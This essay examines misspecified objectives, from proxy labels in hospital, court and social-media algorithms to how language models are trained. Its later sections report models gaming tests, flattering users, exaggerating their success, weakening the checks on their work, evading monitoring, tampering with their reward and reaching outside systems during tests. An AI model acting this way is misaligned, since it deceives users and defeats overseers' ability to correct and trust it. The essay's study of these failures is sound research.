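An assistant in an assistance game acts, observes how a person responds, and adjusts. Many of the systems that hospitals, courts and companies use only predict something about a person, and people decide how to act on the prediction. Such a system can't resist correction or plan ways to raise its score. If it still does harm because of its objective, Russell's diagnosis also applies to machines that don't plan.

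A prediction system has a fixed objective. Training minimizes its average error in predicting a *label*, the outcome recorded for each past case. When nobody has recorded the outcome users care about, developers substitute a recorded one, known as a proxy label.

### Medical costs in place of medical needs

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex health problems extra attention from nurses and more appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose patients. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used tools. They had access to its inputs, scores and objective, which outside researchers rarely get.

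The study's sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its program and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. At the same scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia.

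The algorithm's developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, and it did so without using race as an input. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach even for insured patients, and that distrust and discrimination also reduce how much care Black patients receive.

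A simple example shows why accurate predictions didn't help. Suppose each chronic condition costs $10,000 a year for White patients and $7,900 for Black patients. A predicted cost of $38,000 would then correspond to 3.8 conditions for a White patient and 4.8 for a Black patient, even if the system predicted cost perfectly.

To measure the gap's effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

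The researchers also used the hospital's data to train three new algorithms that differed only in the label they were trained to predict. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
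| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but it was still far below the simulation's 46.5 percent. This is probably in part because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, while an algorithm has to predict them from the previous year's data.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

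Human review had corrected much less. Doctors had a large say in who enrolled, and 19.2 percent of enrolled patients were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, while selecting those with the worst predicted health from the same score groups would have made it 26.9 percent.

### Arrests in place of crimes

Courts use risk scores to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. COMPAS, one of the best-known tools, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Jacobs and Wallach point out in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) that this definition counts false arrests and misses every crime that doesn't lead to an arrest.

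Racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for offenses that police go looking for, such as drug and traffic offenses. Some researchers have therefore tested risk scores against arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tests whether these arrests are a better proxy for offending, using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim, both listed as Black or White.

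Police made an arrest in 56 percent of incidents with White offenders and 42 percent of those with Black offenders. The gap was widest for aggravated assault (62 and 44 percent) and robbery (36 and 19 percent), and small for murder and rape. Much of the gap came from differences between places. In Tennessee, 54 percent of simple assaults in the Nashville area led to an arrest, compared with 26 percent in Memphis. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but Memphis accounted for half of the state's incidents with Black offenders and 5 percent of those with White offenders.

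Suppose two people, one in Nashville and one in Memphis, each have a 40 percent chance of committing one more assault. The chance of another arrest is about 22 percent for the person in Nashville and 10 percent for the person in Memphis. A tool that could tell the cities apart would learn to rate the person in Nashville as about twice as risky.

Here the proxy tends to understate the risk from Black offenders, the opposite of the bias that critics of arrest data usually worry about. A developer who adjusted the scores for the usual bias could make them worse. Fogliato and colleagues couldn't supply a correction. The estimated effect of an offender's race changed in size, and sometimes direction, depending on which crimes they included, and some of the differences between places may come from how police keep records.

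The records also contain no better label, unlike those at the hospital. According to a national survey, victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. Developers usually discover a model's mistakes by testing it on cases they held back from training, but those cases have the same kind of label. Passi and Barocas (2019) observe in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that if both sets of labels are wrong in the same way, there is no way to know when the model is making mistakes.

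### Engagement in place of value

Social media companies rank posts by how likely each user is to engage with them. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) based its ranking on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this matched what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the difference in each rating between the algorithm's selection and the most recent tweets,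 in standard deviations, which measure how much that rating varied.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies, from the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

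People liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better overall, but liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent is a poor guide to which political tweets people want.

The researchers also ranked the same tweets, about twenty per person, by whether people said they wanted to see more like them. This ranking selected less angry and less partisan tweets, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility toward the reader's opponents was about as common as before. Twenty tweets may have been too few to provide a better mix. Still, users' stated preferences are also a proxy if the goal includes anyone else's interests, such as the community well-being that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender left out.

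In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues for a stronger claim, that an algorithm that maximizes clicks will learn to change its users so that their clicks become easier to predict, and that this may push them toward more extreme views. Milli and colleagues didn't test this. They surveyed people right after each tweet, so their results can't show lasting change. They cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on political polarization after two weeks to three months. But those experiments measured feelings about political groups, not how predictable users' clicks were. They also couldn't detect changes that reach everyone, such as writers producing angrier posts because the algorithm promotes them.

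Whether an algorithm has an incentive to change people depends on how far ahead it optimizes. Suppose tweet A has a 30 percent chance of a click and leaves the user unchanged. Tweet B has a 25 percent chance but raises the chance of a click on each of the next ten tweets from 30 to 40 percent. An algorithm that ranks tweets only by the next click shows A. One that maximizes total clicks across all eleven tweets shows B, because the expected total is 4.25 clicks with B and 3.3 with A.

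A ranking built from predictions about individual tweets looks more like the first kind. But companies also run experiments to find which version of an algorithm brings users back, and they keep that version. This process could select a version that changes people even if it only makes predictions about the next tweet. Russell's mechanism is therefore plausible for systems that plan over many recommendations and possible for simpler ones, but the Twitter study supports only the weaker claim that engagement is a misspecified objective.

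### How developers end up with a bad label

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe, such as intelligence or social class. They call such a thing a *construct*, and they check whether a measure has *construct validity*, meaning roughly that it captures the construct and not something else. Jacobs and Wallach argue that AI developers should run the same checks. One is to ask what else affects the measure. Medical costs, for example, also depend on access to care. Another is to compare a system's scores with related facts it didn't use, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with laboratory results.

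Comparing a new measure with an established one is a less reliable check, because both may have the same flaw. For example, COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools trained on arrests, which share its flaw.

Developers often start without a clear definition of what they want to predict. Passi and Barocas describe a company that sold car dealers the contact details of people with poor credit who needed a car loan. Its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The team first defined a good lead as someone a particular dealer would finance, but few dealers shared their decisions, so it tried to predict credit scores instead. It had approximate scores for only about 10 percent of leads, and people in the industry considered 500 the important threshold, so the team settled on predicting whether a person's score was above 500. The models did little better than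 chance, and the company stopped the project.

Each substitution made sense given the available data, but it changed who would benefit. Matching people to dealers would have repeated the dealers' past preferences. The threshold would have excluded everyone below 500, including people some dealers might have financed. The team never explicitly discussed these consequences. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) reports something similar from a study of other data scientists, who weighed a label's validity against how easy it was to predict, how simple it was and what it required. They often acknowledged that the result was imperfect.

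In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) use causal diagrams to distinguish poor proxies from other problems with labels. They write $Y^*$ for the outcome people care about and $Y$ for the recorded one. They recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which developers imagine a model that predicts $Y$ perfectly and ask what would still worry them. With the hospital algorithm, the whole gap in illness would remain even if the predictions of $Y$ were perfect.

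Past decisions can also distort a label that measures the right thing. Suppose one group of patients has a 50 percent chance of a medical emergency without help and another has a 30 percent chance. If an earlier program reduced the first group's risk to 20 percent, a model trained on those outcomes will rank the second group as higher risk. A hospital that followed the model would take help away from the people who needed it most.

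In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 systems that use predictions about individuals to make decisions about them, and examined eight closely. They describe seven flaws, including the mismatch between label and goal. They think these flaws are hard to fix technically, and that people should treat such a system as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids them.

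The hospital's 84 percent reduction counts against the claim that a bad label is hard to fix. But Wang and colleagues are right that fixing the label isn't enough. Even a perfect forecast of illness doesn't show who would benefit most from extra care, and the hospital assumed that the sickest patients would. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) argues for studying what happens when an organization acts on predictions, not just how accurate they are. For a care program, this could mean comparing patients who received help with similar patients who didn't.

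### Three explanations of the same harm

The hospital's problem fits Russell's view. People optimized a measure that left out something important, and optimizing it better would not have helped. However, the harm from a pure predictor has a limit, unlike the harm from a planner. Once the hospital algorithm predicts cost perfectly, it can't favor patients with better access to care any more than it already does. A planner rewarded for low costs could go further and make care harder to get. The case therefore supports Russell's claim that objectives are incomplete, but not his claim that a wrong objective becomes ever more dangerous as systems become more capable.

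The predictions became harmful when health systems treated predicted cost as a measure of need. An insurer could have used the same predictions to plan its budget without causing this harm, so a full account has to include what people used the predictions for as well as the objective.

The case also supports the engineers' view, since the manufacturer kept its system, changed the label and removed most of the measured bias. The difficult part was finding the problem, which took researchers with unusual access to both scores and medical records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for choosing the least biased of several labels from a small sample, and tests it on the same three labels with data from 1,024 patients. A hospital could run such a check before using an algorithm. The check works only if someone has recorded a better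 label, which is why the courts' problem is harder than the hospital's.

The organizational view explains why the manufacturer used cost. Insurance claims record costs for every patient, and the care programs were partly meant to save money. An industry evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted costs. A developer who predicted illness instead would probably have done worse on that test. In the hospital experiment, the patients selected by the illness-based algorithm accounted for 12.1 percent of costs, compared with 16.5 percent for those selected by the cost-based one.

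Incentives may also affect which labels companies fix. The hospital algorithm's manufacturer could sell a better measure of health to the same customers. If a social media company stopped ranking by engagement, people might spend less time on its site, so evidence that users dislike the political tweets may not persuade it to change.

### Whether uncertainty would have helped

If the hospital algorithm had been designed to allow for uncertainty about whether cost was a good measure of need, it would still have combined the possible relations between cost and need into a single score for each patient, as an algorithm with a fixed objective would. The averaging argument applies because the algorithm took no actions and received no corrections. The score might have been better, but only if the developers had supplied good guesses about how cost relates to need. As Guerdan and colleagues point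 out, a model can't learn the relation between $Y$ and $Y^*$ from past data that never recorded $Y^*$.

Doctors' decisions would have given the algorithm some evidence of need, but perhaps not very good evidence. The doctors enrolled only slightly more Black patients than random selection among patients with the same scores would have. An algorithm trained to treat their choices as a reliable guide to need would have kept most of the gap.

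The developers would have done better to treat the right measure of need as uncertain. They could have trained separate models on cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions and compared the results, as decision analysts do in a sensitivity analysis. The share of Black patients in the top group ranged from 14.1 to 26.7 percent depending on the label, so it would have been worth asking clinicians which measure was closest to the program's purpose.

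A social media ranking algorithm could make better use of uncertainty about what people value, because it chooses what they see and can observe how they respond. It could treat a click as weak evidence that someone values a post, and occasionally ask them. Companies already get some answers from surveys and "do not recommend" buttons, but too few to replace clicks as the main signal. More answers would help an algorithm learn what each user wants to see, but not how much weight to give people on the other side of an argument, whose posts that user would rather not see.

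## Whether a trained language model has a fixed objective

The hospital algorithm's objective was to predict medical costs. No one can state a large language model's objective as briefly, because its developers train it in stages, each with a different objective, and its users then give it instructions. Whether Russell's critique applies to such a model depends partly on which of these counts as its objective.

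### The stages of training

Training begins with next-word prediction. At each point in a huge collection of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training software then adjusts the network to lower the average of

$$-\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the word that actually comes next. If the network gives "birthday" a probability of 0.5 after "happy" and the guess is right, the loss is 0.69. At 0.9 it would be 0.11. Engineers choose the formula and the text, and both stay fixed. But the right answers come from millions of writers, who weren't trying to specify what a machine should do.

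A model with only this training continues text, which isn't always what a user wants. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a case in which someone asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, how to steal from a grocery store. It responded with more questions, including how to get away with murder. Developers therefore train the model further on example conversations. According to *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), pairs of paid participants produced these conversations for ChatGPT, with one person in each pair playing the machine.

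Next, people compare answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The usual formula for the probability that someone prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, given prompt $x$, is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. An answer that leads by 1 point should win 73 percent of comparisons, and one that leads by 3 points should win 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

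The formula does not distinguish disagreement from error. If 60 percent of people prefer a blunt answer and 40 percent a gentle one, the blunt answer scores 0.41 higher. The gap would be the same if everyone preferred bluntness but picked the wrong answer 40 percent of the time. The resulting objective depends on the developers' guidelines, people's comparisons, and the network's scores for all the answers nobody compared.

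In the third stage, developers usually hold the reward model fixed and use reinforcement learning to change the language model $\pi$ so as to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model as it was before this stage, and $\beta$ determines how heavily drifting away from it counts. The best solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

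Suppose the original model gives a candid answer 90 percent of the time and a flattering one 10 percent of the time, and the reward model scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. The optimal trained model gives the flattering answer 45 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 86 percent of the time with $\beta = 0.5$. So even perfect training doesn't produce a model that always gives the highest-scoring answer. The original model's probabilities are effectively part of the objective, although nobody specified them.

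Finally, developers use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or software with tests. The reward might be 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. This stage comes closest to the standard model, because somebody wrote the objective explicitly, but the objective can still be misspecified. If the task is to write a sorting program and the tests use three lists, a program that just stores the three sorted lists earns full reward. People often write such tests to catch honest mistakes, assuming that the programmer is trying to solve the problem.

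### Four things called the objective

Suppose a user asks a trained model to get a project's failing tests to pass. At least four things could count as its objective:

- The *training loss* is the number that the software lowered while adjusting the network. Nobody needs to compute it once training has ended.
- The *reward model* scored answers during training but usually plays no part in the user's conversation.
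- The *instruction* is what the user typed. It is new in each conversation, and here it probably leaves out that the user wants working software.
- The *acquired aims* are whatever the network's behavior tends to bring about across many situations. There may be several, or none worth the name.

A route planner has no such ambiguity, since it chooses routes using the formula its designer wrote. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a success metric, which guides learning, from a target state, which an agent acts to reach, and notes that the two can differ when an agent stops learning after deployment. The loss and the reward model are success metrics, while the instruction and any acquired aims are closer to target states.

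Shah and colleagues use a related scheme that distinguishes the ideal objective designers have in mind, the design objective they use, and the revealed objective that best describes the system's behavior. A user's instruction doesn't fit easily into this scheme because it comes after the designers have finished.

### The learned reward as one more fixed proxy

The simplest way to apply Russell's critique is to treat the reward model as the objective. It is an imperfect proxy for what people want, and Gao and colleagues' experiments showed that optimizing it too hard makes answers worse. These problems remain even when the proxy is learned from people instead of written by hand.

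Spizzirri extends the criticism to Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write principles to guide a model's training. He argues that telling a model to be helpful and harmless states a conflict between two values without resolving it. He thinks problems start when a specification stops changing in response to its effects. On this view, a fixed specification is often good enough for a closely supervised tool but becomes dangerous in an autonomous system.

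Marklund and colleagues make the strongest claim of this kind. They write that their results, including the theorem about how much information a safe objective needs, apply to any objective that modern industrial development produces. They include rewards fitted to human choices, counts of passed tests, and combinations of these.

But the theorem concerns an agent that fully maximizes such an objective, and a deployed language model may not be one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers often stop training early and then freeze the network, so it isn't explicitly optimizing anything about outcomes when people use it. They leave open when such a system is safe. The theorem therefore covers the reward used in training, but it applies to the finished model only to the extent that the model acts as if it were still maximizing that reward.

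The drift penalty has the same form as the constraint in Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law, and they count it as a way of limiting capability. But their guarantee starts from policies that contain no information about the world. A pretrained language model contains a great deal of such information, including how to do harm, so their proof does not show that staying close to it is safe.

### Aims that nobody chose

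Another view is that the critique misses its target, because people can't install an objective in a neural network at all. They can only reward behavior and see what the network learns. A basic reinforcement learning step shows why these differ. After the model produces answer $y$ and earns reward $R$, the software changes the network's weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

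where $\eta$ is a small step size. This makes a rewarded answer more likely next time. The reward sets the size of the change, but the network need not receive it as an input or represent it in any way. Suppose a model earns a reward for correcting a user's arithmetic. It might have done so because of a tendency to help, a tendency to find fault, or an interest in the reward itself. The step strengthens whatever produced the answer.

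Some researchers conclude that trained agents don't optimize reward, a view that *Two notions of a goal* also discusses. Their argument seems to refute the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward seekers *by definition*, but it doesn't show that training never produces them. Whenever the most helpful action in training isn't the one that earns the most reward, a model that aims at reward will score better than one that aims to help, and training will favor it. Language models are also trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning starts, so they may already have the relevant concepts for training to strengthen.

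Experiments show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, where it earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This failure, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralization.

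Moving the coin in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but designers have to know what to vary. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. Its training reward was correct but did not depend on whether the agent followed color or shape.

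Language models can make the same kind of mistake. Shah and colleagues gave a model called Gopher ten examples of how to evaluate expressions such as $j + o - 6$. Each example included questions to the user about the values of two unknowns before the answer. When the researchers prompted Gopher to evaluate $6 + 2$, it responded, "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to respond with a question before giving an answer.

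This complicates Russell's remedy as well as the standard model. Developers would have to train a machine to be uncertain about people's wishes, and it could learn to ask what people want without having the uncertainty that is supposed to give it a reason to ask. It might then defer to people in every situation its developers had tested and stop deferring in a new one. The theorems about assistance games assume that the machine really has the objective its designers gave it.

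Shah and colleagues suggest a different use of uncertainty. Developers could keep several networks that all fit the training data and consult a person whenever the networks disagree. In CoinRun, one network might run to the coin and another to the wall. Requiring all the networks to agree could mean consulting a person too often, though, and if every network had learned to run right, they would agree and no one would be consulted.

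The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) argues that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. The experiments on goal misgeneralization don't support a claim that strong. Shah and colleagues point out that researchers designed many of the known examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

### Russell on imitation

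Russell's account of language models is closer to this view than to his usual story about King Midas. The December 2023 *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* for the US Senate says that developers train these models to imitate people, not to achieve specific objectives. He considers this worse than a misspecified objective, because nobody knows what the models' objectives are.

In his testimony that July, Russell explained how imitation could produce objectives. People choose each word they write in pursuit of goals such as winning an argument or selling a product, so a network that learns to imitate those choices may learn the goals too. He compares these goals to the separate modes that a multilingual model learns for different languages, and says the conversation can switch them on. His example is a chatbot from Microsoft's Bing search engine that spent pages declaring its love for a journalist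 and urging him to leave his wife. The modes needn't be consistent, so the same model might persuade one user that global warming is a threat and another that it is a hoax.

Some goals that a machine learned by imitating people would be harmless. In the talk *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), Russell says that "imitation learning is not alignment" and distinguishes *common* goals from *indexical* ones. A common goal, such as reducing climate change, benefits everyone who holds it, no matter who achieves it. An indexical goal, such as gaining power, refers to whoever holds it. A machine that copied this goal from a person would seek power for itself, like the robot that tried to drink coffee after watching a person do so.

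The mechanism is plausible, but it is less certain that the resulting goals would be human-like. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in an Open-Ended Task* (2026) tested language models in an environment where people choose their own goals, and found that the models' choices differed from people's and from one another's. This is evidence against close imitation in one task, but the study didn't cover goals such as persuasion or power.

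Not everyone agrees that imitated goals are so dangerous. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction and reject them all. One of their reasons is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a faithful imitator would be unlikely to do so. This is reassuring about the first stage of training, but the later stages reward models for results, including some that no person has achieved.

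### Instructions with their unstated limits

Imitation might also weaken Russell's critique. The coffee robot was dangerous because its objective left out what people take for granted, and human text is full of such assumptions. A model trained on enough of it can probably explain that "fetch some coffee" doesn't permit killing anyone on the way. It may also treat the instruction roughly as Russell wants, as evidence of what the person means.

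Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, without further assumptions, observing people's behavior isn't enough to separate what they want from the mistakes they make. *Large language models can provide normative assumptions* argues that language models can supply those assumptions, because people's shared judgments about wants and mistakes appear in text. It also warns that a model might write well about human flourishing without meaning the same thing by it as people do, or might extend the idea badly to new cases.

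Russell replied to Rodney Brooks that a machine can understand what people care about and still give it no weight. That reply is less convincing for language models, because training rewards a model for acting on its understanding of a request. The model may therefore learn to understand requests and to act on that understanding together. If developers reward passing tests regardless of what the user meant, however, the model could still understand a request without acting on that understanding.

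In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that safe instruction-following doesn't require perfect values. A machine that pursued long-term outcomes as hard as it could would need nearly perfect values to be safe. A machine that follows instructions mainly needs to reject harmful options when they come up, and it might do so reliably for strange reasons. Image classifiers, for example, make some mistakes that no person would make, yet are dependable enough for many uses. Carlsmith still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on this in machines smarter than people.

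### What each view predicts

These views can all be partly right, since one model might exploit a bad test in one task and read an instruction sensibly in another. But they predict different patterns of failure:

| View | Where failures should appear | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| The learned reward is a flawed proxy | In behavior that the training reward scores highly | Correcting the reward or optimizing it less |
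| Training produces unintended aims | In new situations, often in behavior that the reward would score badly | More varied training |
| Imitation produces human-like aims | In behavior people also show, varying with the conversation | Less imitation of people's self-interested behavior |
| Models understand unstated limits | Mainly where training rewarded ignoring those limits | Better understanding and clearer instructions |

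The effect of greater capability depends on why models fail. It should help if they misunderstand people, but if they exploit a flawed reward, it should make them better at finding flaws. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that a model with the wrong aim could do more damage once it understands the world better, because it would plan more competently toward that aim.

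Even a well-documented failure can be hard to classify. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it answered the question about stealing from a grocery store with detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training contained few harmful questions, so it may have learned to be informative whatever the question. However, OpenAI had told the people comparing answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the advice. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that their choices on such questions were inconsistent. As with the cleaning robot that threw out a laptop bag, scoring the behavior with the original reward would help show which explanation is right.

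## What the failures of current language models show

In 2025, OpenAI published enough about one failure to allow at least a rough check of this kind. On April 25 it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

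Suppose, for example, that a candid answer scores 3 on the main signal and 1 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 2 and 4. If ratings have weight $w$, the totals are $3 + w$ and $2 + 4w$, so the flattering answer scores higher once $w$ exceeds one third. This can happen even when both signals are useful. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

If OpenAI's assessment is right, the objective was wrong, because the combined reward favored flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the reward didn't match it.

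OpenAI's checks before release also included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the update, so OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such doubts block a release even when the numbers look good.

OpenAI fixed the problem about as quickly as LeCun could have hoped. It started the release on a Thursday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. But many people could have used the new version in those five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week and concedes that a single default personality can't capture every preference.

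A case from 2026 is easier to classify as a misspecified objective, because the reward itself favored the unwanted behavior. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) describes how OpenAI made a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" persona. The reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned mischievous creatures. OpenAI then trained later models on the resulting answers, and several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on goblins and gremlins.

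### Cheating that models recognize

In June 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, reported that such models were exploiting flaws in its tests instead of solving the tasks. Rogero reproduces its results for different wordings of a prompt:

| Addition to the prompt | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
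| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The code will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every rate is a multiple of 5 percent. If METR ran each version 20 times, the difference between 80 and 70 percent is two runs, so it isn't clear that any of these additions helped.

METR found that the models showed awareness that users would object to such strategies, and disavowed them when asked, so they weren't simply confused about what people wanted. Rogero adds that models sometimes cheat even as their written reasoning mentions the instruction not to. In another benchmark, 72 percent of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, and its author thinks that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem solving. So a model may know that an instruction exists and still interpret it in a way that permits what it is doing.

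These results suggest that understanding people's unstated limits would not be enough, since the models ignored limits that people had stated. They support Russell's reply to Rodney Brooks that a machine can understand what people care about and give it no weight. They don't show where the tendency came from, because METR tested finished models, whose scores on its tasks no longer changed the network, and outsiders can't see which exploits were rewarded in training.

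OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, came closer to answering this. They trained o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, to hold certain beliefs about what users, developers and the grading program each preferred, then observed what it did when these preferences conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 favored the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. The experiment involved only one model, with artificially supplied beliefs, but it is fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning can turn a grader's approval into something like an aim. This is compatible with the argument that a network need never represent its reward.

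If models cheat because they exploit flawed rewards, more capable models should find more flaws, but the evidence is mixed. Rogero cites a study by the software company Cursor in which more capable models generally cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. A second benchmark had the same result, except among Anthropic's Claude models, and a third had the opposite result. The comparison also depends on which tasks researchers choose, because models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. The cheating has clearly become more sophisticated.

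Outside tests, too, language models exaggerate their success and weaken the checks on their work. The research group Transluce found high rates of both in records of real programming sessions, and nearly 2 percent of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

### How cheating spreads

Language models can misbehave even where misbehavior isn't rewarded, which suggests that a flawed reward is not the whole problem. According to Rogero's summary of a study Anthropic published in November 2025, models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

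That fits the view that training produces unintended aims, because the misbehavior spread well beyond the exploits that earned the reward.

Anthropic then changed the training instructions to tell the model explicitly that reward hacking was acceptable. The model could still exploit the same flaws for the same reward, but it showed much less of the wider misbehavior. One plausible explanation is that a model learns to disregard instructions when it earns a reward by cheating against them, but not when it has permission. Rogero cautions that the method has known gaps and that researchers don't have a good understanding of why it works.

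The same faulty reward had different consequences depending on what the developers had told the model about it, which is evidence against blaming the reward function alone. The flaws in the reward still mattered, since without them there would have been no cheating to spread.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a larger experiment. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of its own training environments, each consisting of a task and the program that scores it. Models had cheated in some of these environments, and reviewers had found the others open to cheating. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other organizations' systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to evade monitoring to cheat on a task. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity simulations on the same model before this training,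 and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

The comparison with the earlier version of the same model makes this good evidence that flawed rewards can produce serious misbehavior. It is weaker evidence about what caused any real incident, because all 80 environments were suspect. By contrast, Anthropic flagged just over 10 percent of its regular training environments when it froze changes to them for about a month in spring 2026, and the problems included broken tasks as well as reward hacking.

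Much in Anthropic's account also supports the view that organizations are to blame. The company had been producing environments faster than it could check them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer. Anthropic now uses a management reform to address misspecified objectives, requiring every fixed environment to pass a new review before it returns to training.

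### Incidents outside the laboratory

In the summer of 2026, several models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems during tests by developers or outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected to the internet.

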